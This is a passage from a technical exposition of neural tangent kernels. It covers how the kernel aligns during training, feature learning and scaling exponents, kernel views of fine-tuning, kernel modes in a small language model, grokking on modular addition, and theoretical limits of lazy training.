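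The final kernel forecasts well because almost all the learning happens after the kernel's eigenvectors have settled. From then on, the kernel is $g(t)K_\infty(x,x')$, where only the factor $g(t)$ changes. This factor acts like a changing learning rate, so the network follows the same path it would have followed with the fixed kernel $K_\infty$. The final function is therefore close to the smallest-norm fit for $K_\infty$.

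A two-layer linear network $f(x)=a\cdot Wx$ shows how the eigenvectors turn. Its kernel is

$$K(x,x')=(Wx)\cdot(Wx')+|a|^2\,x\cdot x'.$$

The second term weights every input direction equally, but training changes the first. If the target is $s\,(w\cdot x)$ for a direction $w$ of length 1, the rows of $W$ turn towards $w$, and the kernel becomes proportional to $(w\cdot x)(w\cdot x')+x\cdot x'$. A linear function along $w$ then has twice the eigenvalue of a linear function along any perpendicular direction. With $L$ layers, this ratio is $L$ instead of 2.

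In the two-layer network, the turn takes a time of order $1/s$, however small the initial weights are. The loss falls only after a time of order $\log(s/\sigma^2)/s$, so smaller initial weights delay this drop. For $s=1$, reducing $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.001 triples the delay.

Tests on linear networks can't show whether the final kernel predicts better, because in this setting the initial and final kernels give the same final function, so the informative tests used nonlinear networks. Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 MNIST images of zeros and ones. The kernel aligned with the labels by about time 50, but the loss didn't start to fall until around time 300. Regression with the final kernel reproduced the network's outputs on test images, and regression with the initial kernel did not. A larger residual network, trained with Adam on 100 CIFAR-10 images, gave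 similar results.

These experiments used whitened images, whose principal components are rescaled to have equal variance. Without whitening, the kernel first turns towards the target direction multiplied by the data's covariance. Suppose two input coordinates have variances 4 and 1 and the target depends equally on both. The kernel first turns towards (4, 1), which is 31 degrees away from the correct direction (1, 1), and has to turn back while the loss is falling. The eigenvectors therefore change during the main phase of learning, and the argument for a single kernel fails. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the final kernel predicted the network less accurately than on whitened ones, but still much better than the initial kernel did.

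### Turning towards one target

If training mostly aligns the kernel with the function being learned, the initial kernel's ranking of all the other functions should still hold afterwards. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested this after the relabelling experiment that ranked modes by difficulty. They trained LeNet on CIFAR-10 images labelled by the sign of mode 500 of its initial kernel. After 100 epochs, they measured how well each of the first 1,000 initial modes aligned with the initial kernel and with the trained one.

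Alignment rose for every mode because the network's gradients had grown longer. It rose far more for mode 500 than for any other, and the relative alignments of the rest barely changed. Roughly, training added one strong pattern to the kernel and otherwise rescaled it. This may help explain why the initial kernel ranks tasks well. Each task in the relabelling experiment was a separate training run that started from the same ranking.

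A second experiment tested whether the turn is useful by training three models to predict the sign of mode 400.

- An ordinary ResNet18 fitted the training labels quickly.
- A linearised ResNet18 with the initial kernel fitted them much more slowly, but had the highest test accuracy.
- A linearised model with the trained ResNet18's final kernel also fitted them quickly, but its test accuracy was about as low as the ordinary network's.

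The second and third models differ only in their kernels, so the change of kernel accounts for both the faster fitting and the lower accuracy. Kernels taken after a few epochs of ordinary training already gave much worse test accuracy than the initial kernel.

The earlier example of five evenly spaced points on the circle suggests how this can happen. There, the initial kernel leads the network to learn mostly $\cos\theta$ even if the target is $\cos4\theta$. A kernel that then strengthens what the network has learned so far will fit the five labels faster without bringing the function any closer to the target. This is because the kernel aligns with the network's current function, which may match the target only at the training points.

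For ordinary image labels, the guess is often good. On the earlier task of separating two groups of CIFAR-10 classes, the kernel's change during training greatly improved test accuracy for some architectures. A later kernel therefore better describes what the network has learned, but it is not always better for the task.

### Fixed kernels fall further behind as data grow

The performance gap between a network and its initial kernel can widen with more data. In many tasks, test error falls roughly as a power of the number of examples, and a larger exponent means a faster fall. Vyas and colleagues found realistic settings in which networks had significantly larger exponents than both their initial empirical and infinite-width kernels. In such settings, adding a fixed few percentage points to the kernel's accuracy would not give the network's accuracy across dataset sizes.

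They also took kernels from networks pretrained on a fixed number of examples. These kernels still improved more slowly than the networks did as the dataset grew. Fort and colleagues found that a kernel from epochs 30 to 90 matched the full network, but this doesn't contradict the slower improvement, because their kernel came from training on the whole dataset.

Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*, explain one source of the gap. They studied data whose labels depend on only some input directions. When a two-layer network learns features from such data, its input weights grow much more along the informative directions than along the uninformative ones, and the ratio between the two grows as $\sqrt p$ with the number of examples $p$. This has the same effect as shrinking the data along the uninformative directions. Lazy training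 doesn't get this benefit, because a fully connected network's initial kernel treats all directions alike.

For inputs with $d$ coordinates and labels that depend on only one of them, they predict an error exponent of $d/(3d-2)$ for lazy training and $(2d-1)/(3d-2)$ for feature learning. With ten coordinates, these are 0.36 and 0.68. They also trained a 16-layer convolutional network to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones and measured exponents of about 0.3 for the initial kernel and 0.5 for the trained network. At those rates, 100 times as much data cuts the error about fourfold with the kernel and tenfold with the network.

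The final kernel performed as well as the network, and slightly better on the largest datasets. Paccolat and colleagues froze it and used it to learn from a second training set of the same size, so its performance can't be explained by the kernel having adapted to that set's labels. But they note that feature learning does not generally beat lazy training for fully connected networks on standard image tasks.

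### Scaling with training time

*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2025) presents a theory that predicts from the initial kernel when feature learning will speed up training. If the loss under a fixed kernel falls as $t^{-b}$ with training time $t$, the exponent $b$ depends on the initial eigenvalues and on how the target is spread over the modes. When $b$ is below 1, the target has an infinite kernel norm, so no finite weight change in the linearised network can produce it exactly.

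In their model, if the loss falls as $t^{-c}$ with $c$ below 1, the kernel grows as $t^{1-c}$. By time $t$, the network has then learned about as much as a fixed kernel would in time $t^{2-c}$, which gives a loss of $t^{-b(2-c)}$. The two expressions for the loss must agree, so

$$c=b(2-c),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad c=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

For $b=0.5$ the new exponent is 0.67, so training 1,000 times as long cuts the loss 100-fold instead of about 32-fold. If $b$ is above 1, the kernel stops growing and the exponent stays at $b$, although feature learning can still lower the loss by a constant factor.

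The formula matched four-layer networks that learned functions on the circle. It also matched convolutional networks trained on a million synthetic digits, where $b$ was 0.30. On CIFAR-5m, where $b$ was only 0.075, the loss followed the formula at first and later fell faster than predicted. This may be because the model can only recombine the features present at the start, while a real network may develop others.

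By the same reasoning, the time to learn a single mode scales as $\lambda^{-1/(2-c)}$. For the hardest targets, where $c$ is close to zero, this approaches $\lambda^{-1/2}$, the scaling that Karkada and colleagues measured for single polynomials in a somewhat different setting.

Bordelon and colleagues also predict that an architecture that beats another in the lazy limit will still beat it when both learn features. They suggest that this could make kernels useful for architecture search, but say the prediction needs more testing. Kernel scores have a poor record on real image classifiers, which is a reason for caution.

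### A disputed test of very wide networks

Liu and colleagues question whether the kernel describes even very wide networks. They simulated 1,000 observations with 15 input coordinates from the tangent kernel of a one-hidden-layer network, and trained on two thirds of the observations. Over 50 trials, networks with 10,000 units per layer had average errors of 0.21 with one hidden layer and 0.19 with two. Regression with the matching kernels had an error of 0.063. Adding the second layer reduced the networks' error by 7% and left the kernels' error almost unchanged.

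The result is a reason not to replace a trained network with its kernel formula, but it doesn't show that the kernels changed during training. The formula assumes unlimited training, but the networks stopped after 3,000 or 6,000 epochs at a low learning rate, so they may not have learned the slow modes. A network's random initial output also adds error at new inputs. Comparing each network with its own linearised version after the same number of steps would separate these two effects from kernel change. Lee and colleagues made that kind of comparison and found close agreement at similar widths.

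### Fine-tuning from pretrained weights

Fine-tuning trains an existing network further on a new task, often with few examples. The initial kernel is then the kernel at the pretrained weights, and anyone with the model can compute it before fine-tuning starts. The lazy approximation is also more plausible here, because a network that already does most of what the task requires needs only small weight changes.

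Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' results suggest that a later kernel should forecast best on new tasks that resemble the one the network has already learned. Training on one target raises the kernel's alignment with that target, so similar tasks need smaller weight changes, and smaller changes keep the linear approximation accurate. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* reports that earlier work by Wei and colleagues found that regression with the pretrained kernel came within 6 percentage points of fine-tuning's accuracy on several image recognition tasks.

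*A Kernel-Based View* tested the idea on 14 language tasks, including topic classification and textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). It mainly studied prompt-based fine-tuning, which turns a task into predicting a word. To classify a film review, for example, one can add "It was" to the end and compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" as the next word. When kernel regression solved a task well, a fixed kernel could often describe the course of fine-tuning too.

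A meaningful prompt is important for this behaviour because it lets the model use predictions it already makes, so the weights need to change less. The same kernel analysis helps explain why methods such as LoRA, which restrict weight changes to a small subspace, can work nearly as well as full fine-tuning. A large enough random subspace roughly preserves the inner products between gradients, and therefore the kernel.

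These findings show that fine-tuning often follows its initial kernel, but not how far it can depart from that kernel. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linearised version, and shows that suitable regularisation, an added constraint on training, can bring fine-tuning close to linear. The kernel's spectrum can then predict how different fine-tuning choices will perform. This prediction is most reliable when fine-tuning is set up to stay near the pretrained model, and less reliable for long training on a very different task.

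### Grammatical features in a language model

A trained network's kernel can also be used to look for what the network has learned. Lin tested whether the leading modes of the small language model Gemma-3-270M match grammatical categories. The data were 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Lin chose 128 passages for each of eight parts of speech, so that both the next word in the story and the word the model predicted belonged to that part of speech. An automatic tagger also labelled six features of the predicted word, such as past tense.

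For each of the model's 18 layers, Lin computed the top 25 modes of the kernel for one weight matrix and compared them with the top 25 principal components of the layer's activations. For each feature, Lin chose the best mode and the best component on half the passages and scored them on the other half. The score is the probability that a random passage with the feature ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows six of the 14 features.

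| Feature of the predicted word | Best kernel mode | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel modes scored higher on 13 of the 14 features, all except third person, averaging 0.89 against 0.85. The best modes all came from layers 12 to 16, in the later part of the model.

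The advantage is consistent but small, and the design may favour the kernel because the labels describe the word the model is about to predict. The kernel is built from gradients of those predictions, while principal components use only the activations. Lin also notes that the model and dataset are small, the stories are unusually simple, and the evidence is correlational. The model may not use a mode that separates nouns from other words to produce nouns, and Lin did not test whether changing the model along such a mode would change its output.

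## What can the kernel at initialisation not foresee?

A fixed kernel spreads its learnability evenly over all the functions that its symmetries treat alike, but a network that learns features can concentrate on the target function. The initial kernel is therefore a poor predictor when the target is one of many functions with the same eigenvalue, as in modular addition.

### Modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. With 29 numbers, the count returns to 0 after 28, so 20 + 15 gives 6. Lin trained a two-layer network on this task. Each number enters as a one-hot list, which has 29 entries, with a 1 in the number's own position and 0 everywhere else. The input $x$ joins the lists for the two numbers $a$ and $b$, and the network has one output for each possible answer:

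$$f(x)=V\,(Wx)^2.$$

The network has 512 hidden units, each of which squares its input, and no biases. Lin trained it on 70% of the 841 pairs, using the squared loss and AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights a little at every step. The network fitted its training pairs early, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed near zero until about epoch 75, then rose to 100% by about epoch 100. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

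After training, the kernel for a single output had two blocks of 56 leading modes, with a sharp drop in the eigenvalues after each block.

- The block with the larger eigenvalues contained waves in one input, such as $\cos(2\pi ka/29)$ or $\cos(2\pi kb/29)$.
- The other block contained waves in the sum $a+b$ and the difference $a-b$.

Each of these four families has 28 waves, a sine and a cosine at each of 14 frequencies, so two families fill a block. Lin compared the blocks with the families by summing squared inner products. A perfect match scores 28, and random directions scored about 1.8. The single-input block scored 27.5 with the waves in $a$, and the other block scored 26.5 with the waves in the sum. Networks trained with 19, 23 or 31 numbers also had two blocks of the expected sizes.

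The waves in the sum solve the task. For a candidate answer $c$,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{14}\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{29}$$

equals 14 if $c$ is correct and −½ if it is not. The single-input waves are no help on their own, because every answer is equally likely when only $a$ or only $b$ is known.

### What the initial kernel contains

The single-input block exists before training. Lin traced it to the kernel of the input weights $W$, which for output $c$ is

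$$K_W(x,x')=4\,(x\cdot x')\sum_j V_{cj}^2\,(w_j\cdot x)(w_j\cdot x').$$

For one-hot inputs, $x\cdot x'$ counts how many numbers two pairs share in the same position. It is 2 for identical pairs, 1 if only $a$ or only $b$ matches, and 0 otherwise. At initialisation the rest of the formula is about the same for every choice of numbers, so shifting all the values of $a$ by one step hardly changes the kernel. Waves are eigenfunctions of a kernel with this shift symmetry, as they are on the circle.

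The infinite-width kernel gives the exact eigenvalues. With standard normal weights and the output divided by the square root of the width, the input weights contribute $4(x\cdot x')^2$ and the output weights contribute $4+2(x\cdot x')^2$. The total is

$$K(x,x')=4+6\,(x\cdot x')^2,$$

which is 28 for identical pairs, 10 for pairs that share one number and 4 for all others. Now take a function $g(a)$ that averages to zero. The 29 pairs with the same $a$ contribute $(28+28\times10)\,g(a)=308\,g(a)$. The remaining pairs contribute $(10+28\times4)=122$ times the sum of $g$ over the other values of $a$, and that sum is $-g(a)$. The eigenvalue is therefore $308-122=186$. The same kind of calculation gives the other two eigenvalues on the full table of 841 pairs.

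| Functions | Number of modes | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 3,724 |
| Functions of $a$ alone or $b$ alone | 56 | 186 |
| Everything else, including waves in $a+b$ | 784 | 12 |

The 28 waves in the sum are among 784 modes with the same eigenvalue, so a lazy network would learn the correct addition table no faster than a table of random numbers. This comparison excludes the part of the random table that depends on $a$ or $b$ alone.

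Lin suggests that the network's use of waves might have been predicted from the initial kernel. The single-input block is weak evidence for this, because the 28 waves in $a$ can be combined into any function of $a$ that averages to zero. The block would match them equally well if the task had nothing to do with waves. The match with the waves in the sum is more informative, because these cover only a small part of the 784-mode group. That match was small at initialisation and grew during training, fastest around the time the network began to generalise.

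### Why a lazy network gets held-out pairs wrong

The kernel also explains why accuracy starts near zero. The kernel value between a pair outside the training set and a training pair is 10 if the two pairs share a number and 4 if they don't. The lazy network's prediction for a pair outside the training set, ignoring the random initial output, is therefore a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$.

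Suppose the held-out pair $(a, b)$ adds up to $c$. Each answer occurs only once for each value of $a$ and once for each value of $b$, so no training pair with the same $a$ or the same $b$ has the answer $c$. Most other answers do occur in such pairs, which raises their scores. The lazy network therefore gives the correct answer one of the lowest scores, and its accuracy falls below the 3.4% expected from guessing.

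Learnability would be misleadingly high here. With 589 training pairs, the conservation law leaves about 532 units of learnability for the 784 modes in the large group, or 0.68 per mode. This average covers the whole table, including the 70% that the network has memorised.

The problem extends beyond this architecture. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that any kernel method that treats the numbers interchangeably must see at least a constant fraction of all possible examples to learn modular addition, however large the addition table is. It also proves that two-layer networks with squared activations can generalise from much less if training keeps the largest weight small. In a version of the task with the squared loss, the fraction they need shrinks roughly as $1/p$, where $p$ is the number of values. In the usual classification version, it shrinks at least as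 fast as about $1/p^{1/3}$.

Their experiments support the link with lazy training. The kernel hardly changed until the networks had fitted the training data, and then changed drastically. Starting from smaller weights, which lets the kernel change sooner, reduced the delay and could remove it.

The point at which generalisation begins is also hard to predict from early training. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Chopra, 2026), every transformer memorised its training data within 250 steps, but test accuracy first reached 95% anywhere from step 6,500 to step 21,000. The effective rank of the weight matrices fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, too late to predict generalisation. Limiting the rank of the embedding, the matrix that turns numbers into vectors, from the start of training kept 15 of 20 runs from generalising.

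### How training raises the right modes

In the trained two-layer network, each hidden unit's input is approximately a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ of the same frequency. Squaring this input multiplies the two waves, and

$$2\cos A\cos B=\cos(A+B)+\cos(A-B).$$

The hidden activations therefore contain waves in the sum and the difference. The kernel of the output weights compares these activations, so the same waves become leading modes. Most of the unwanted terms cancel in the output because their phases differ between hidden units.

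Models other than neural networks can also make this change. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) obtained grokking from kernel regression with a method called a recursive feature machine, which repeats three steps.

1. Fit the training data with the current kernel.
2. Compute the gradient of the fitted function with respect to its input, and average $\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$ over the data. The resulting matrix $M$ records which combinations of input coordinates affect the output.
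3. Build $M$ into the kernel's measure of similarity between inputs, and fit again.

After enough repetitions, test accuracy on modular arithmetic rose quickly from near zero to perfect. The matrix $M$ gradually became block-circulant, meaning each row within a block is a shifted copy of the one before. Trained neural networks developed features with the same structure.

A small example shows how a circulant matrix can help. Suppose $M$ replaces the exact match between $a$ and $a'$ with a wave, $\cos\omega(a-a')$, where $\omega=2\pi k/29$, and does the same for $b$. If the kernel squares the total similarity, it contains the term

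$$2\cos\omega(a-a')\cos\omega(b-b')=\cos\omega(s-s')+\cos\omega(d-d'),$$

where $s=a+b$ and $d=a-b$. The kernel now compares pairs by their sums. On the full table, the waves of frequency $k$ in the sum and difference have eigenvalue 420.5, behind only the constant. The waves in one input have an eigenvalue of at most 210.25.

The theorem by Mohamadi and colleagues covers only kernels chosen before seeing the data, so this success doesn't contradict it. They point out that any learning algorithm can be rewritten as a kernel method if the kernel may depend on the training data, so the useful distinction is between a kernel fixed in advance and one that adapts to the task.

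Infinite width does not prevent a theory from predicting what a network learns, either. Mean-field theory describes a wide network by the distribution of its units' weights, and allows that distribution to change with the task. *Mean field sequence*, an introduction to the theory of wide networks that learn features, says that a mean-field analysis of a related infinite-width model would have revealed the modular-addition algorithm even if nobody had found it by studying a trained network.

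### Different seeds, different frequencies

Lin also trained a one-layer transformer on half of the 841 pairs, with the cross-entropy loss. The transformer used only a few frequencies (1 and 12 in the main run), while the two-layer network used all 14. The top five modes of the final weight matrix's kernel matched the sum waves at frequencies 1 and 12 with a score of 3.97 out of 4.

A few frequencies are enough because even one wave, $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/29)$, is highest at the correct answer. But with frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours 0.977, so a small error could change the result. Adding frequency 12 with equal strength raises the correct answer's score to 2, while the best wrong answer scores 1.38.

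Other random seeds led to different frequencies. Across four more runs, the transformer used two to four frequencies and reached test accuracies between 67% and 100% after 4,000 epochs. The leading modes matched the sum waves less closely in the runs that had not fully generalised, with a match score of 4.36 out of 8 in the least accurate run.

No calculation from the infinite-width kernel could have predicted these choices, because that kernel is the same for every seed. Symmetry also rules out a general preference for some frequencies. Multiplying every number by 12, modulo 29, relabels the numbers but keeps all the sums correct, and it turns a wave of frequency 1 into one of frequency 12. Because 29 is prime, any frequency can be turned into any other by a multiplication like this. Relabelling the numbers, like swapping words in a text, leaves the transformer's infinite-width kernel unchanged,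 so all 14 frequencies must have the same eigenvalue.

At most, this kernel can support a statement about probabilities, such as that the 91 possible pairs of frequencies are equally likely across many runs. Predicting the frequencies in a single run would require information that breaks the symmetry, such as the run's initial weights or training pairs. The empirical kernel contains some of that information, but Lin's experiments don't test whether this kernel predicts the frequencies.

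### Lin's later work on kernel modes

The match between modes and waves left open whether the network used the corresponding directions in its weights. In July 2026, PIRAMID, a research group that applies ideas from physics to interpreting neural networks, described a follow-up test. Removing the weight-space directions that correspond to the sum-wave modes reduced the network's accuracy much more than removing the same number of random directions. This is evidence that the directions matter to the computation, though the test covers only a network that has already learned the task.

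At the time, the group planned to apply the method to larger models and to compare it with sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features in activations. It also hoped that changes in the kernel might give early warning of grokking.

Lin announced in *Progress Report* (25 November 2026) that the programme was giving kernel modes a lower priority as a way to find features. The post describes an attempt to explain the modular-addition results with mean-field theory. Lin wanted to know whether, in other settings, a gap would also open in the spectrum after the network learns its features, and whether the eigenvectors would also turn towards those features during learning. The work included a new analysis of how a model changes as it trains.

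The decision is about how to interpret trained networks, so it doesn't affect the initial kernel calculated above. But modular addition is unusually simple, and the earlier results come from one small language model, so neither gives a strong reason to expect equally clear blocks in a large model.

### One hidden direction among 100

Modular addition is one example of a general limitation. Suppose the inputs have $d$ coordinates and are spread evenly over a sphere, but the target depends only on $t=u\cdot x$, the input's coordinate along one unknown direction $u$. A fully connected network's infinite-width kernel must divide its learnability equally among all harmonics of the same degree.

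For $d=100$ and degree 3, the number of harmonics is

$$\binom{102}{3}-100=171{,}600.$$

By the conservation law, each of them has a learnability of at most $n/171{,}600$ on average when there are $n$ examples. Learning half of a cubic function of $t$ therefore takes at least 85,800 examples, however deep the network is. The number of examples needed grows as $d^k$ for a function of degree $k$ in $d$ coordinates, so increasing the coordinates from 100 to 1,000 would multiply the number needed for the cubic function by about 1,000.

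The direction itself consists of only 100 numbers, and finding it can be much easier. Let the sphere have radius 10, so that each coordinate has variance 1, and let the target be

$$y=t+h(t),$$

where $h$ is proportional to $t^3-2.94t$, a harmonic of degree 3, and has an average square of 1. Averaging $y\,x$ over many examples gives $u$, because the cubic part averages out. With 2,000 examples, the random error in this average has a squared length of about $100\times2/2{,}000=0.1$, compared with 1 for $u$. The estimated direction then has a cosine of about 0.95 with the true one.

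Fitting a cubic function along the estimated direction would recover about 75% of $h$, whereas a fixed kernel with the same 2,000 examples would recover at most 1.2%. This two-step procedure is simpler than training a network, but a network that learns features can do something similar by turning its input weights towards $u$ and then fitting a function of one variable.

*A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network* (Mainali, 2026) explains a model by Rubin and colleagues in which this happens. The model describes the probability distribution of a two-layer network's weights given the data. The hidden units' weights initially have no preferred direction. At a certain point, groups of units align with the useful direction, and performance on new data changes abruptly. The network can use the easy linear part of a target to find the direction and then learn a harder cubic part.

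The saving depends on that easier part. If the target is $h(t)$ alone, the average of $y\,x$ is zero and gives no information about $u$. Feature learning would then need another signal and might need far more than 2,000 examples.

Feature learning can also make generalisation worse. Dogan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, studied targets that depend on a few directions and split each hidden unit's weights into a part along those directions and a part perpendicular to them. Training the perpendicular part amplified variation unrelated to the target. In simulations, a ReLU network generalised better when the perpendicular part's directions were fixed than when they were trained.

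### A few relevant coordinates

The same counting applies to targets that depend on only a few of many coordinates. The Boolean cube with 100 coordinates has 161,700 parities of degree 3, and they all have the same eigenvalue in a fully connected network's kernel. Learning half of one of them with that kernel takes at least 80,850 examples.

Far fewer examples are enough to determine the parity. Each random example without label noise rules out about half of the wrong candidates, so 25 examples leave only the correct one more than 99% of the time. Finding it this way requires searching through all the candidates. Gradient descent can't do that, so it needs some signal that shows which coordinates matter.

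### Does gradient descent need the kernel to have a head start?

In *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) asked whether a network can learn a task when its initial kernel is no better than guessing. They measured a kernel's edge, which is the error from always outputting zero minus the error of the kernel's best moderately sized predictor. If the labels are 1 and −1 and the loss is half the squared error, always outputting zero gives an error of 0.5, so a perfect predictor has an edge of 0.5.

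If the network's output starts at zero everywhere, the kernel must have some edge for gradient descent to succeed reliably. The first step then follows the average of $y\,\nabla_\theta f(x)$, whose squared length is the alignment defined earlier. In practice the gradient is an estimate, with an error of up to $\tau$. If the true average is shorter than $\tau$, the estimate could be zero and the weights might never move. So gradient descent can be sure to succeed despite any error of this size only if the average is longer than $\tau$.

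An average of that length also gives the linearised network something to use. If no gradient is longer than $C$, moving the weights the right distance along the average gives an edge of at least

$$\frac{\tau^2}{2C^2}.$$

Estimating the gradient from $m$ examples gives an error of about $C/\sqrt m$, so with a million examples, the kernel's guaranteed edge over guessing is only about half a millionth. Its test error would look no better than guessing, even though the full network could learn the task perfectly.

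Malach and colleagues constructed a task with this kind of gap. The label is the parity of a few unknown coordinates. On most inputs, the coordinates are independent and average zero. On a small fraction of inputs, each coordinate averages ½. With three relevant coordinates, the product of the label and a coordinate averages ¼ on these biased inputs if the coordinate is relevant and 1/16 if it is not.

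Gradient descent can use this difference to find the relevant coordinates. The model was designed to start as a linear function and to output the parity of the coordinates whose weights pass a threshold, so it solves the task exactly once gradient descent has found them. A kernel can also use the difference, but it gains almost nothing on the unbiased inputs when there are many possible parities. If 1% of the inputs are biased, its edge is at most about 0.005. The model is artificial, but it shows how a signal too weak to give useful predictions can still guide feature learning.

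The guarantee disappears if the initial output is not zero. The first step follows the average of $(y-f_0(x))\,\nabla_\theta f(x)$, so it also depends on the network's own output $f_0$. This average can be large even when the labels have no alignment with the kernel. The weights then move for reasons unrelated to the labels, and may reach a point where the labels do affect the gradient. Malach and colleagues constructed cases where the initial kernel had exactly zero edge and gradient descent still reached arbitrarily low error.

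For the squared loss, if gradient descent succeeds from a nonzero start, the tangent kernel at some other random choice of weights provably has an edge over random guessing. But choosing those weights may require knowledge of the input distribution. If one kernel has to work for every input distribution, gradient descent can learn some tasks on which every kernel of reasonable size has an exponentially small edge. Low alignment at ordinary random weights is therefore evidence that a lazy network will struggle, but it doesn't rule out success by a network that learns features.
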